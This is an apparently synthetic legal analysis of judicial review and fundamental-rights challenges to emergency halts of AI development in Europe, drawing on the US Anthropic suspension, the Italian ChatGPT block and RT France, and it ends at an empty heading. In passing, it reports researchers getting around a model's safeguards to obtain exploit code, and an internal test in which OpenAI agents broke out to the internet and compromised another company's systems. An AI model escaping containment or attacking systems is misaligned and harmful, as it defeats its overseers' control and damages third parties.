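# Judicial review and fundamental-rights challenges to emergency halts of AI development in Europe

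## Halt orders and the courts that would review them

A halt order is an urgent, binding order by a public authority to stop training, running or offering an AI model. It takes effect before any court has examined it. AI developers have property, contracts and, in Europe, rights that courts enforce, so a government that halts a model can expect a lawsuit within days. In judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. No European court appears to have ruled on such an order, so predictions have to rest on related cases, such as those on data-protection blocks and lockdown closures. The United States has carried out a halt, so it is clearer what one looks like in practice.

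On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyber-defenders. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a government letter. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter was an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States. It did not specify the national-security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) adds that the government has not published the directive or stated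 its legal basis.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. These results come from the company's own tests, and the government has published no evidence against them. Anthropic did not dispute that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected to the procedure, which it said should be statutory and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

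On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had been willing to litigate in a separate dispute, in which the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) recounts that a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". But a developer that expects its product back within weeks, and needs the same officials' goodwill for its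 next release, has good reason to negotiate before suing.

British customers lost the models too. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the episode raised the question of technological sovereignty. But those customers had nothing to challenge at home, because European courts review decisions by European authorities, and no European authority had made one.

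### Who could order a halt in Europe

Few legal powers are designed to stop AI. Perez examined forty instruments of AI governance, including statutes, international codes, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Seven contained binding requirements for stopping AI: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. He counted a requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or made a developer build in the capacity to stop.

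Thirteen of the forty instruments are American state statutes on companion chatbots, which Perez lists individually, and without them the figure is seven out of twenty-seven. More important, he looked only at instruments whose core task is to govern AI. That excludes export-control law, which the US government used in June, as well as data-protection law, telecommunications law and general emergency powers. A government without an AI statute may still have many other legal powers it can use, which is why most of the useful European precedents come from other fields.

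One provision of the EU AI Act, Article 93, covers general-purpose models themselves, which can serve many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission "may request" a provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level, the Commission may also request measures to reduce that risk. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, but is not required to. The power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

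The model order, an invented example used here and throughout, helps show how well this power would fit an order against training. In it, an authority suspends one training run for 90 days, which the developer says costs it €3 million a day, or €270 million in all. No authority has issued such an order, and a court would want to test the developer's figure.

The Commission would have trouble issuing the model order under Article 93, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's presence on the market. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the Act's definition of making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, which does not cover training. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market,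 as gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) notes.

The Commission could defend a pause in training as a measure to reduce risk, which is a wider category than withdrawal. It could also point to Article 52, which requires a developer to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, possibly before training ends. And a model need not be on sale to count as placed on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that building a model into the provider's own system can be enough, and that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. These arguments are strongest where the run updates a model that Europeans already use. They look weak for a first run on an unreleased model, where the developer would first argue that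 the Commission had no power to act.

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national market-surveillance authorities handle most of the rest (Orrick, 2024). Those authorities can act against AI systems, the products built on models. Under the usual Article 79 procedure, as Perez describes it, the authority evaluates the system, gives the operator at most fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and imposes its own ban if the operator fails to do so. That is quick for product regulation but slow for an emergency, so a national government in a hurry would more likely turn to data-protection, communications or security law. The Act leaves national security largely to the member states, so the legality of an order on that ground would depend mainly on domestic statute.

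Perez found no AI statute in force in the UK as of July 2026. Unless Parliament adopts one of the proposals for shutdown powers, a minister ordering a halt would have to rely on legislation written for another purpose, and a judge would first ask whether that legislation authorises the halt.

### The routes to court

The court depends on who signed the order, and so does the time the developer has to sue.

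| Who issued the order | First court | Time to sue | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | General Court of the EU, Luxembourg | Two months, plus ten days for distance | Appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice |
| National authority in the EU | Usually a national administrative court | National law decides: generally one month in Germany, two in France | National appeals, questions of EU law to the Court of Justice, then Strasbourg |
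| UK minister | High Court | Promptly, and within three months at most | Court of Appeal, Supreme Court, then Strasbourg |

The developer would challenge a Commission order by bringing an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It could argue that the Commission lacked competence, broke an essential procedural requirement, infringed the Treaties or another rule of law, or misused its powers. Fundamental-rights claims fall under the third ground and would rely chiefly on the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property, in Articles 16 and 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter binds EU bodies, and member states when they implement EU law. A cloud company that lost the developer as a customer would find it much harder to bring a challenge, because anyone other than the addressee normally has to show that the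 order concerns it directly and individually.

A court would first have to decide whether a Commission "request" under Article 93 can be challenged at all, because Article 263 does not cover recommendations and opinions. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* gives the Act's assurance that the Court of Justice can review all "decisions" the Commission takes under the Act, but it is unclear whether a request is a decision. Under the third paragraph of Article 93, the Commission acts "by decision" when it makes a provider's commitments binding, while the first paragraph uses no such phrase. The Commission could argue that a request is only a preliminary step, since a provider that refuses may be fined and can challenge the fine.

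The developer can probably sue at once. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice looked past the form of an act and asked whether it had binding legal effects that distinctly changed the applicant's legal position. A request under Article 93 seems to do that, since Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for not complying with the request itself. Under EU competition law, by contrast, the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision, and a company that ignores a simple request cannot be fined for not answering.

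Article 94 supports the same reading. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows, it extends to model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds of its measure. It must also tell the company what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them, which would be odd if there were no remedy. The authority must give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If urgency makes this impossible, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly. So in an urgent case the Commission could lawfully act before hearing the company, but it could not send a letter with as little detail as the one Anthropic described.

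None of this is settled, and a cautious developer would file within the two months anyway. Alternatively, a developer could ignore the request and contest the fine. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the provider a hearing before it imposes a fine, according to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the amount. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover below €9 billion, that is less than the €270 million it says complying with the model order would cost. Defying the request might look less expensive to such a company, but it would risk its standing with the regulator that oversees all its future models.

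If a European official obtained a pause through a purely informal request, a court would probably find no act to annul. In the US, OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 because the government asked it to, and Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements.

When a national authority issues the order, the developer first challenges it in that country's courts, which can quash a national measure but cannot declare an EU act invalid. If the authority was carrying out a Commission decision, a national judge who doubts the decision's validity must refer the question to the Court of Justice. But the Court held in *TWD* (1994) that a company cannot challenge a Commission decision through a national court if it could without any doubt have challenged the decision directly and missed the deadline.

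In the UK, the High Court would ask whether the minister had the power to order the halt, followed a fair procedure and reached a rational decision. The EU Charter no longer applies there, but the European Convention on Human Rights still does, through the Human Rights Act 1998.

A company can apply to the Convention's court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, only after exhausting its remedies in the national courts, and must do so within four months of the final domestic decision. The case must be against one of the 46 states that belong to the Convention. The EU is not a party, so nobody can bring a case against the Commission in Strasbourg. A developer halted by the Commission could challenge there only what a member state did to enforce the order.

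### Four different things to ask for

A developer may ask a court to suspend a halt order now, to annul it later, to award money, or to find that the state violated the developer's rights. It can win on some of these requests and lose on others.

Suspension matters most for the model order because the order lasts only 90 days, while an ordinary case in the General Court takes well over a year. Starting a case does not stop the order. In the EU courts the developer must apply separately for interim relief, a temporary suspension that lasts until judgment, and must show, among other things, that waiting would cause it serious and irreparable harm. Without interim relief, judgment would come long after the training run had resumed. A developer that used its full two months to prepare would already have lost some €180 million by the time it filed, with two thirds of the 90 days over.

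Annulling a halt order is still useful after the order has expired. Annulment removes the order from the legal record, deters the authority from repeating it on the same grounds and can support a claim for damages. The developer would have to persuade the court that it still has an interest in a ruling, and a realistic prospect of a second order would help.

To obtain damages from the EU, a claimant must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, actual loss, and a causal link between the two. An order that is unlawful because the Commission gave inadequate reasons may not meet that standard. National systems have their own rules, and some allow limited compensation even when the authority acted lawfully.

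A halted developer could also bring a claim to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, relying mainly on the Convention right to property. The court can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot quash the order. Its ruling would come years too late to save a training run, though it may change what governments do next time.

### Proportionality, step by step

Whichever court hears the case, much of the argument is likely to be about proportionality. To be proportionate, a measure must have a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, go no further than needed, and burden the affected party no more than the aim justifies. Before that test applies, Article 52 of the Charter requires that the law provide for the restriction. If the authority had no power to suspend training, the developer wins without the court having to assess the risk.

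If the authority has the power to issue the model order, the order's aim is easy to defend when the authority fears that the model could help people attack hospitals or power grids, since public safety is a legitimate aim everywhere. The developer's best chance at this stage is to show that the authority had another motive, such as protecting a domestic competitor or punishing a critic. The American judge who blocked the Pentagon's label did so on similar grounds, calling it "classic First Amendment retaliation".

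Next, the suspension has to contribute to the aim, though it need not remove the danger. The authority must therefore explain what the 90 days are for. The pause has a function if officials intend to test the model's latest saved version and the developer is to repair what they find. If nobody plans to do anything during the pause, the order only delays the risk by three months. The developer might also show that it can move the same run to a data centre abroad, beyond the authority's reach, although making this argument could damage its reputation.

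The developer would probably put most of its effort into the third step, necessity. It has to identify a measure that burdens it less and protects the public just as well. It might propose a renewable 30-day suspension, which by its own figures would initially cost €90 million. Or it might offer to continue training under outside supervision and promise not to release the result. The authority would reply that such a promise does not protect the public when the danger arises before release. That reply is stronger than it was a year ago, because an incident in July 2026 caused harm without a public launch. As Perez recounts, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found ways to communicate with each other and broke out to the open internet, and some 700 of them compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

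Necessity can also change while an order is in force. In the case of the June directive, the filter that met the government's concern was a milder measure than a worldwide withdrawal, but it did not exist on 12 June, and Anthropic built it during the freeze. A European judge applying this test might therefore accept a complete halt on the first day and find it excessive by the third week. In an annulment action, however, the EU courts generally assess an act on the facts at the time of its adoption. A developer whose situation has improved would do better to ask the authority to lift the order, and to challenge a refusal.

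The last step is to weigh the burden against the benefit. Judges do not usually do this in figures, but figures help to show what they are weighing. Suppose the authority fears an accident that would cause €27 billion in damage, and the suspension would prevent it entirely. The order's expected benefit exceeds its €270 million cost if the probability of the accident is above 1%. If the suspension would only halve the risk, the probability has to be above 2%. If the developer could recover a third of its loss by renting its idle chips to others, the cost falls to €180 million and both thresholds fall by a third. Deaths are harder to convert into euros, and courts give them far greater weight than lost revenue.

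The probability is the hard part because there may be no reliable estimate of it. The developer will argue that the authority guessed, and the authority will reply that it could not wait for more evidence. EU courts give public bodies considerable latitude in complex technical assessments and tend to intervene only when an error is manifest. Under that standard, an authority could defend the model order without proving that the risk exceeded 1%, but it would need a reasoned assessment and evidence that could plausibly support it.

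## Italy's ChatGPT block and other orders to stop AI data processing

Data-protection authorities have come closer than other European regulators to ordering an AI halt. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, they can forbid a company to use personal data, and a chatbot cannot serve people without processing what they type. Italy's authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, used this power against ChatGPT in March 2023. *Challenges to Fundamental Human Rights in the age of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Laulhé Shaelou and Razmetaeva, 2024) describes this as the first attempt of its kind in the EU and says it revived the debate over whether such bans are proportionate.

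### The block and OpenAI's return

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of subscribers' card details. The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March its president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). He relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority restrict or ban processing, temporarily or permanently.

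The Garante's president signed the order alone. Its internal rules allow this when there is no time to convene the other members, who must then ratify the measure at their next meeting, within thirty days, or it loses its effect from the start. They ratified this one on 8 April.

*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) sets out the president's findings. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on them. ChatGPT's answers about people were sometimes false. OpenAI's terms limited the service to people aged 13 and over, but the company did not check anyone's age. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain how it was complying and to defend itself. Disobeying the order carried a criminal penalty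 as well as a fine.

The Garante appears not to have heard OpenAI before acting. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists no contact earlier than an email of 3 April in which the company offered to meet. An authority may postpone the hearing in a real emergency, but the president never explained what the emergency was. Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer, made this objection within days, in a mailing-list message that Benedetto (2023) quotes. The objection is a good one, because ChatGPT had been available since November 2022 and the failings the president listed dated from its launch. The leak was new, but he did not include it among his findings.

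OpenAI could also have argued that the order went further than necessary, because the Garante could have set a deadline for fixing the same problems while the service kept running. The Garante would probably have answered that children were using ChatGPT every day and that, without an age check, nobody could separate their data from adults'. Its president gave the missing age check as one reason the order covered everyone in Italy. OpenAI might also have fixed the problems more slowly if it had kept the Italian market.

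No judge heard these arguments. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023). The order concerned data rather than the service itself, but withdrawing the service was the only quick way to comply. OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Over the next two days, the company wrote to offer cooperation and ask the Garante to lift the order.

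On 11 April the Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet seven conditions, and agreed to suspend the order as soon as it did. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data and ask users their age. It had to let people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training and have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted. As the legal basis for training on users' data, it had to replace its contract with them with either their consent or "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that allows processing without consent if the interests of the people affected do not outweigh the company's. Two further demands, for a plan for proper age verification and a media campaign whose content the Garante would approve, had later deadlines. The Garante did not require OpenAI to retrain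 or delete any model.

OpenAI reported on 28 April, 29 days after the order, that it had met the seven conditions, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again that day, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). OpenAI had not done everything the Garante asked. It was still researching how to correct false answers, and its age screen admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had consented, although the Garante had asked it to keep out all minors. The Garante nevertheless welcomed the company's progress and left the service running.

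No court seems to have reviewed the block while it was in force. The Court of Rome's later account of the dispute mentions OpenAI's dealings with the Garante but no legal challenge to the block. As a foreign company, OpenAI had sixty days to challenge it in an Italian court. ChatGPT was available in Italy again with about half that time left, and by then OpenAI had little to gain from suing.

### The fine and the Court of Rome

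The Garante's investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. On 2 November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, in a decision announced on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 leak, had started training without identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about the use of their data and had no system for checking ages. Part of the fine was for the media campaign of May 2023, one of the conditions negotiated for ChatGPT's return, because OpenAI had placed notices and an interview in newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante.

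OpenAI challenged the decision before the Court of Rome on ten grounds (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). On 21 March 2025 the judge suspended the €15 million fine, provided that OpenAI obtained a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. The new campaign was already on hold because filing the case had automatically suspended it. On 18 March 2026 the judge annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante was the wrong authority to take it.

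Under the GDPR, when a company's processing affects people in several member states, the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act within its own territory. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings three weeks earlier, and the GDPR has no rule for cases already under way when a company gains an EU establishment.

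The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. In the Board's view, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing infringements, which it had passed to Ireland, and that it could still punish those that ended before February 2024. The judge rejected the distinction. The Board had written that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, which implies that it can arise with others. A court also has to know which authority is competent before it examines the merits, and the Garante's approach would require it to classify every infringement before deciding competence.

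She did not examine the other nine grounds, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out in a critique reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). A company under investigation in one country may now have a reason to set up in another before the first authority finishes. However, this is only one judgment from a first-instance court. When Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) appeared, the Garante was still waiting for the court's reasoning before considering an appeal.

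The judgment does not imply that the 2023 block was unlawful, since no lead authority existed in March 2023. It also does not prevent another block. The judge noted that Article 66 of the GDPR lets any authority concerned take provisional measures on its own territory when it has to act urgently, even if another authority leads. Such measures can last at most three months, about the length of the model order. To block ChatGPT today, the Garante would probably have to use Article 66 and show why it could not wait for the Irish authority. The president did not have to show that in 2023, and his reasons would hardly have been sufficient.

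The case also suggests how long a developer might wait for a judge. The Rome judge scheduled the hearing on suspension on 12 February 2025 and ruled 37 days later, on 21 March. At €3 million a day, a developer under the model order would lose €111 million in that time, compared with €87 million over the 29 days of OpenAI's negotiation. The comparison may be unfair to the courts, because a judge would probably treat a halted service as more urgent than a fine, but it helps to explain why OpenAI went to the Garante first.

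### Grok and Meta's training data

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. In August 2024 it applied to the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. It acted under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes this as the first time a lead authority had used such powers against AI. The proceedings ended in September because X agreed to permanently stop using the data, so the High Court did not rule on whether the training was lawful.

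Regulators usually act first and leave the company to challenge them in court, as the Garante did with OpenAI. Section 134 reverses that order, so the Irish authority had to persuade a judge before it could compel X to do anything. The order it sought was not a halt order under the definition used here. A developer would much prefer the Irish procedure, because it can contest the evidence before it loses any training time. But the regulator may be too late if the danger could materialise within hours.

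The same authority had obtained a longer pause two months earlier without going to court. In June 2024 Meta agreed to postpone training its language models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. It resumed in May 2025, after improving its notices and objection procedure, removing identifying details from the data and adding filters to the models' output.

A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, still considered the training unlawful and asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe's highest court*, Meta was due to start four days later.

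The Cologne judges examined the case only quickly, as is usual in urgent proceedings, but they did consider its substance. They accepted that training AI is a legitimate interest and that Meta had no milder means that would work as well, because training needs very large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise. In weighing that interest against users' rights, they considered it important that Meta used only public posts, which search engines could also find, and left out direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users could also object or make their posts private. The consumer organisation also argued that Meta was combining data from two of its services in breach of the EU's Digital Markets Act, but the judges did not think Meta was combining an individual user's data in the way the Act forbids.

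This ruling comes closest of these cases to a judicial test of an AI training halt, and Meta, the developer, won. But Meta had spent the previous year making its plan easier to defend, and the Irish authority had by then decided not to stop it. The judges would have found it harder to side with Meta if its own regulator had opposed the plan. The court also moved faster than the one in Rome, rejecting the consumer organisation's application in the same month it was filed.

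Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, had supported the injunction and was preparing to use his own urgent powers under Article 66. He dropped that procedure after the Cologne ruling and the Irish decision, but told Computer Weekly that he still thought the training should stop and that the Court of Justice would eventually decide. In mid-2025 the consumer organisation was still considering whether to pursue the main action. Meta had started training by then, so a final judgment against it would come after its models had been trained on the data.

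### Meta's challenge to an urgent decision

Meta did go to court over a ban on its targeted advertising. In 2018 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained that Facebook and Instagram tracked users to target advertisements without a valid legal basis. The Irish authority handled the complaints, but other national authorities thought it was too slow. In summer 2023 Norway's authority used Article 66 to ban the practice in Norway for three months. Meta asked the Oslo District Court to suspend the ban, and the court refused in September.

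Norway then asked the EDPB to make the ban permanent and extend it to the whole European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The Board agreed on 27 October 2023. As EDPB (2023) announced, the Irish authority followed the Board's instructions on 10 November and banned Meta from processing data for behavioural advertising on the basis of contract or legitimate interest. Meta began asking European users to accept personalised advertisements or pay for a version without them. At the same time, it challenged the Board's decision in the General Court in Luxembourg.

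Courthouse News' *Meta battles EU regulators over emergency order on targeted ads* reports that Meta told the hearing the Board had taken a permanent decision through an emergency procedure, without giving Meta a real opportunity to respond. Meta wanted the judges to review every step that led to the ban, including the Norwegian decision. The Board replied that it had to end a long-running breach affecting millions of people, and that it had banned only the use of two legal grounds for personalised advertising, not the advertising itself. Its lawyer added that if the Luxembourg court reviewed the Norwegian decision, it would take over the work of Norway's courts. Judge Ulf Öberg also said he was puzzled why the court should review that decision in these proceedings. Norway, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU supported the Board. The judges reserved their ruling.

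Meta's complaint about permanence would not help a developer against the model order, which ends after 90 days. It might help if the authority kept renewing the order without ever holding the full hearing it skipped at the start. The right to be heard is a more useful argument for a developer, because an urgent order will nearly always cut the hearing short.

Meta also had to show that it could sue, since the Board had addressed its decision to the Irish authority. The General Court had dismissed a similar case by WhatsApp, another Meta company, for this reason. The Court of Justice overturned that dismissal on 10 February 2026, according to Chrysostomides' *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). The Court of Justice held that the Board's decision had directly changed WhatsApp's legal position, because the Irish authority was bound to follow it and WhatsApp had to change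 its relationship with its users. This gives only limited support to a developer challenging a Commission "request" under the AI Act, because nobody disputed that the Board's decision was binding on the Irish authority.

### Why companies settle, and why a capability order is different

In four of these episodes, regulators tried to stop an AI company from using people's data. OpenAI, X and Meta changed their products or plans before any court had ruled on whether they had to. The fourth, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did not engage with the Garante, whose ban on its chatbot was still in place in March 2026. Four episodes are too few to calculate a settlement rate, and disputes settled in private are the least likely to become known.

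The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary argues that such interventions improved AI products even though formal penalties failed. OpenAI's privacy notice and opt-out, and the safeguards that Meta added during its pause, support that view. But the interventions may have fared better than the penalties only because nobody challenged them in court. The Garante's fine also seemed sound until OpenAI challenged it, and in the same month a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon. That court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

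The companies settled largely because the authorities asked for changes they could accept. OpenAI wrote notices and built forms, and X gave up one source of training data but kept Grok. A developer under the model order could reach a similar settlement only if the authority said what would end the suspension, such as a particular test or a stronger filter. Anthropic was in that position in June 2026, and its models returned after nineteen days. If the authority is worried about the model's abilities themselves, the developer may have nothing to offer except abandoning the training run, and it would then have much more reason to sue.

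An order about dangerous capabilities would also need different evidence, because the authority would have to predict what a model could do and how people might use it, perhaps from tests whose meaning experts dispute. The developer might not have broken any rule. In the Italian case, OpenAI was arguably breaching existing legal duties. The Garante could establish most of its case by reading OpenAI's website and trying to open an account, and a judge could have checked its findings the same way.

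A data order can also be narrower than a halt to AI development. The Garante's order covered people in Italy, so OpenAI could withdraw from that country and continue everywhere else. If a model could attack computer systems, withdrawing it from Italy would do little, because an attacker abroad could still use it against Italian targets. An order to prevent this would have to stop the model or the training run altogether, and most of the loss would fall on business outside the country that issued it. The authority would therefore have more to justify at the last step of the proportionality test, though it would also be addressing a graver harm than a missing privacy notice.

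An order under data-protection law works immediately and has already taken a chatbot offline. A government might still try to use one against a dangerous model, and could succeed if the developer had broken the GDPR. But the authority would have to base its order on the protection of personal data, and the developer would argue that the authority was using its powers for a purpose the law did not allow. An email from a minister about cyberattacks would be strong evidence of that. Even if the order survived, the developer could end it by removing the personal data or correcting its notices, without making the model any less dangerous.

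## RT France and the test for suspending an EU order

No court ruled on Italy's ChatGPT block while it lasted, but the EU's General Court ruled on an emergency ban on RT France, a French television channel funded by the Russian state, while that ban was in force. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, banned the channel along with other outlets under Russian control. Nobody in the EU could broadcast these outlets or help others broadcast them, whether by cable, satellite or internet. The ban took effect immediately and ran until 31 July, and the Council could renew it.

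In *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022), RT France sued in the General Court on 8 March and asked the same day for the Council's ban to be suspended. The court's president refused on 30 March, because the channel had not shown that its case was urgent and because the Council's interests weighed more heavily. By then the court had decided on its own initiative to speed up the main case. Its Grand Chamber of fifteen judges heard the case on 10 June and dismissed it on 27 July, four days before the ban was due to expire.

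The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France's application* (2022) notes that the RT France judgment was the Grand Chamber's first under the expedited procedure. Three Dutch internet providers also challenged the broadcasting bans in 2022 and waited more than two years for the General Court to dismiss their case in *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025). But even the RT France timetable would be too slow for the model order. A developer that sued within a week, as RT France did, and got its judgment as quickly would have it 148 days after the order, 58 days after the suspension ended.

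RT France also disputed the Council's power to issue the ban. The court held that the French broadcasting regulator's power to punish the channel did not prevent the Council from acting, and that the EU could apply a ban more uniformly than its member states could. The Commission might make the same argument for an AI halt, but the Council was using broad foreign-policy powers, while the Commission would have only those that the AI Act gives it.

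### Acting without a hearing

The Charter gives a company the right to be heard before an EU body takes a decision against it, but the Council banned RT France's broadcasts without hearing it first. EU courts already allowed an exception when the Council freezes someone's funds, because a warning would give the owner time to move the money. The General Court extended this exception to cases of the utmost urgency in which a measure must take effect immediately to work. The ban qualified because war had just broken out, many people expected the war to be short, and the broadcasts could do the most damage in the first days.

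The judges added that a hearing would not have helped RT France. A company that complains about a missing hearing has to show that the outcome might have been different with one. RT France had already made the broadcasts in question, and it told the court that it would have given the Council the same arguments and evidence as in its written pleadings, which the judges did not find convincing.

A developer could do better on this second point because it often has information the authority lacks, such as its own test results or a repair it could install within days. Anthropic's new filter helped end the US suspension in June 2026, so a hearing about such a repair could plausibly lead to a shorter or narrower order. The authority would answer that a developer with advance warning could copy the model to servers abroad, much as the owner of a bank account could move money. That answer is weaker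 if the authority had known about the danger for weeks and could have consulted the developer.

RT France also complained that the Council had given inadequate reasons. The Council had explained the ban in a few short paragraphs that discussed the listed outlets only as a group. The court accepted this because RT France knew the context and could tell why it was on the list. A developer may not know which test result alarmed the authority, especially if the evidence is classified, so it would need a fuller explanation to defend itself.

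### Proportionality and the freedom to conduct a business

Most of the judgment concerns freedom of expression, but the court used much of the same reasoning for the freedom to conduct a business. It first examined the facts, because a decision against a named company needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". The judges reviewed RT France's programmes from 24 to 27 February, in which guests called the invasion defensive and presenters rarely challenged them. All the evidence was public and predated the ban. An authority issuing the model order would likewise need to have its evidence on the day it signs, though a forecast of what an AI model might do is harder to check than recorded broadcasts.

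The court then asked whether a milder measure would have worked. The Council could have banned the channel in some countries only, restricted certain ways of broadcasting or certain content, or required an on-screen warning. The judges thought none of these would be as effective, because nobody could realistically filter the content of a rolling news channel and a warning would have had little effect. They rejected all these options in little more than a paragraph and did not require the Council to show that it had tried any of them first. A developer that proposes supervised training instead of a halt should therefore explain in detail how the supervision would work and why it would protect the public equally well.

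Finally, the court weighed the competing interests and held that peace and public security could justify even considerable losses for a company. RT France said that the ban would cost its employees their jobs and soon force it into liquidation, but the court found no evidence of an imminent risk to its finances. The company could still do some kinds of work, and it belonged to an association funded by the Russian state.

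Article 16 of the Charter also protects the essence of the freedom to conduct a business, which no public interest can override. Because the ban was temporary and reversible, the court held that it left this essence intact. When discussing freedom of expression, the court also noted that RT France could still do research, conduct interviews, produce programmes and sell them to broadcasters outside the EU. Whether an order respects the essence of the freedom therefore depends much more on what the company can still do than on the size of its loss.

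Under the model order, the developer could still sell its existing models and train others, and it could resume the suspended run after 90 days. An argument that the order violates the essence of its freedom would therefore almost certainly fail. That argument would be more persuasive if an authority indefinitely prohibited a company with only one model from running it anywhere.

An authority could try to avoid this problem by issuing one 90-day order after another. The ban on RT France could also be extended, but the judges accepted that it was temporary because it could continue after July only if the Council adopted new legal acts and both the war and the propaganda were still going on. A developer facing its third or fourth suspension would have good reason to ask a court to consider the combined length of all its suspensions.

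RT France said it would appeal (Inforrm, 2022). A developer's lawyers would stress how unusual the case was. The judges repeatedly mentioned the extraordinary context of the war, and the Russian state used the channel for propaganda. A private company whose model has not yet hurt anyone would be a more sympathetic applicant. But the court's reasoning about temporary restrictions does not depend on the war, and the Commission would cite it.

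### What an applicant has to prove

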